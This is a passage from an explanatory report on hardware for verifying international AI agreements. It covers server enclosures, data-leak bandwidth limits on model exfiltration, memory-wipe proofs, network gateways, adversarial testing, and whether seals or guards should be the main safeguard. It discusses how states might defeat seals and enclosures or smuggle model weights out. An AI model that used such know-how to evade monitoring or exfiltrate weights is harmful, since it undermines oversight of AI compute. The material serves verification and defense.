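Unlike a spent-fuel cask, which has thick, continuous walls, an AI server's enclosure needs openings for cooling, because one modern chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing cooling air through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path to the inside, while radio sensors monitor the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside could transfer its heat to a second loop at the enclosure wall. Heat and moving air make radio sensing harder, as they did in the radio experiment on a running server.

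Cables cause a different problem, because an EOSS seal monitors one loop of fiber, while a data center has many cables, and any that cross the monitored boundary could carry hidden data. Power lines and stray radio signals can also leak data. Cankaya considers it realistic to reduce such leaks to less than a kilobit a second, but not to zero. At a kilobit a second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but about 10 megabytes could still leak each day, enough for several long books of text. The limit would therefore protect an agreement better against the secret export of models than against the secret use of a model whose answers are short.

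The host's secrets are also easier to carry away than those of a nuclear plant. The secure facility that reruns samples would hold models and customer data, and Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter. Like the information barriers used for warheads, the facility should release only a minimal agreed result. But it would be more complex than a warhead barrier, which can consist of a few hundred visible components, because it has to run large AI models.

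Cankaya proposes using powerful but untrusted machines for the heavy computing and small, simple devices for checking. The small device would send the powerful machine a request without the host's claimed answer, so the machine couldn't fake a match. The device would then compare the two answers itself. At least three such systems, one each for the host, the inspector and a third party, would receive the same data, and no result would leave until they agreed.

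### Prototypes and paper designs in 2026

Engineers have built and measured some of the parts. *Memory Wipes*, from Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that works on AI verification, describes a way to show that a computer holds no hidden model. The computer fills its memory with numbers calculated from a starting value that the inspector supplies. The inspector then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. If the computer answers correctly in time, its memory had hardly any room for anything else.

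The firm ran the method on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory as well as an attached drive. It also measured how fast the calculation ran on hardware with Nvidia's H200 AI chips. From this it estimates that wiping one tray of a newer Nvidia system would take 43 minutes, or more than 24 hours if the tray's disks are included. A weekly wipe would therefore take less than half a per cent of working time, or about a seventh if it included the disks.

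Other hardware is smaller or less complete than a treaty would need. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use at high resolution, but its sensor lacks the secure enclosure. According to MIRI, Amodo has built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of a single tray. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is creating a pilot system that combines network taps with reruns.

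The boundary gateway has not yet been built in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues tested its logic in a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a typical data-center link. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, because other engineers have built equipment that cleans up network traffic at full speed and stock exchanges already use taps to record trades.

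Independent testers have hardly begun to attack complete systems. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* announces an 18-month project to carry out such attacks. The company will install its equipment on two servers with eight H100 chips each, at a government-funded research institute. The equipment is meant to verify where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they run. The institute will control the attacks, which include physical tampering, and Lucid will not see the test plan in advance. Both have agreed to publish the results even if they are bad.

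This arrangement avoids some faults of earlier seal testing, but the test is small and has no results yet. Lucid says the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". The company also cites a review by Amodo that rated work on physical security, and on making sure taps are correctly installed, as not on track.

### Main safeguard or one layer

Designers disagree about how much should depend on the enclosure. The enclosure is essential in the guarantee-processor proposals, because someone who could open it unnoticed could replace the processor or feed it false data. Cankaya considers seals and PUFs helpful but wants cameras, sensors or guards to watch the equipment constantly, and doubts that anyone will soon be able to build hardware that reliably reveals tampering by a highly capable state without this monitoring.

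Petrie and Aarne partly agree. They think states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, though they can't say what it would cost per device. According to the 2025 proposal, early versions may have to accept weaker security. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the long term, and about whether an agreement should have to work without an inspector present.

The evidence better supports Cankaya's position for the next few years. Testers have defeated a wide range of seals, nobody has published a successful independent test of an enclosure for AI servers, and repairs would repeatedly break inspectors' seals. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* also favors a combination, in which chips attest to their software and outside parties have access to tamper-evident cameras.

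Permanent guards could be affordable at a large data center because its chips are all in one place, whereas they would be too expensive for thousands of scattered uranium drums. The closest precedent may be the missile factory at Votkinsk, where up to 30 American inspectors watched the gate day and night. If each inspector cost €200,000 a year, a team of 30 would cost €6 million a year, about a quarter of the estimated cost of hard disks. Seals would still be useful on spare equipment, unused cable connections and the gateway, which staff should seldom need to open.

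### Who would build the devices

Nvidia, an American company, designs many of the leading AI chips, and the United States restricts their sale to China. If Nvidia added the guarantee processor, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect a hidden function. American officials would have the same concern about a Chinese device that reported on Chinese data centers.

Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly selected chips. Random selection is easier here than with a handful of warhead instruments because an inspector could take hundreds of devices home, but the scans might not reveal every flaw. They also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority result, but acknowledge that a compromised processor might then be able to sabotage the host's chips.

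Cankaya would let each side build its own electronics and jointly inspect only simple optical parts. This avoids the slow joint development that the Russian-built plutonium instrument required, but it requires duplicate equipment and creates a new source of disputes. When two devices give different results, the cause may be cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance on how to investigate, but leaves the procedure to negotiators.

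Hosts would have more to fear from devices that can also switch off their chips. Baker and colleagues advise caution with such devices and suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Petrie and Aarne propose a similar rule for changes to the guarantee processor's software. A first agreement could avoid much of this argument by using equipment that only reports.
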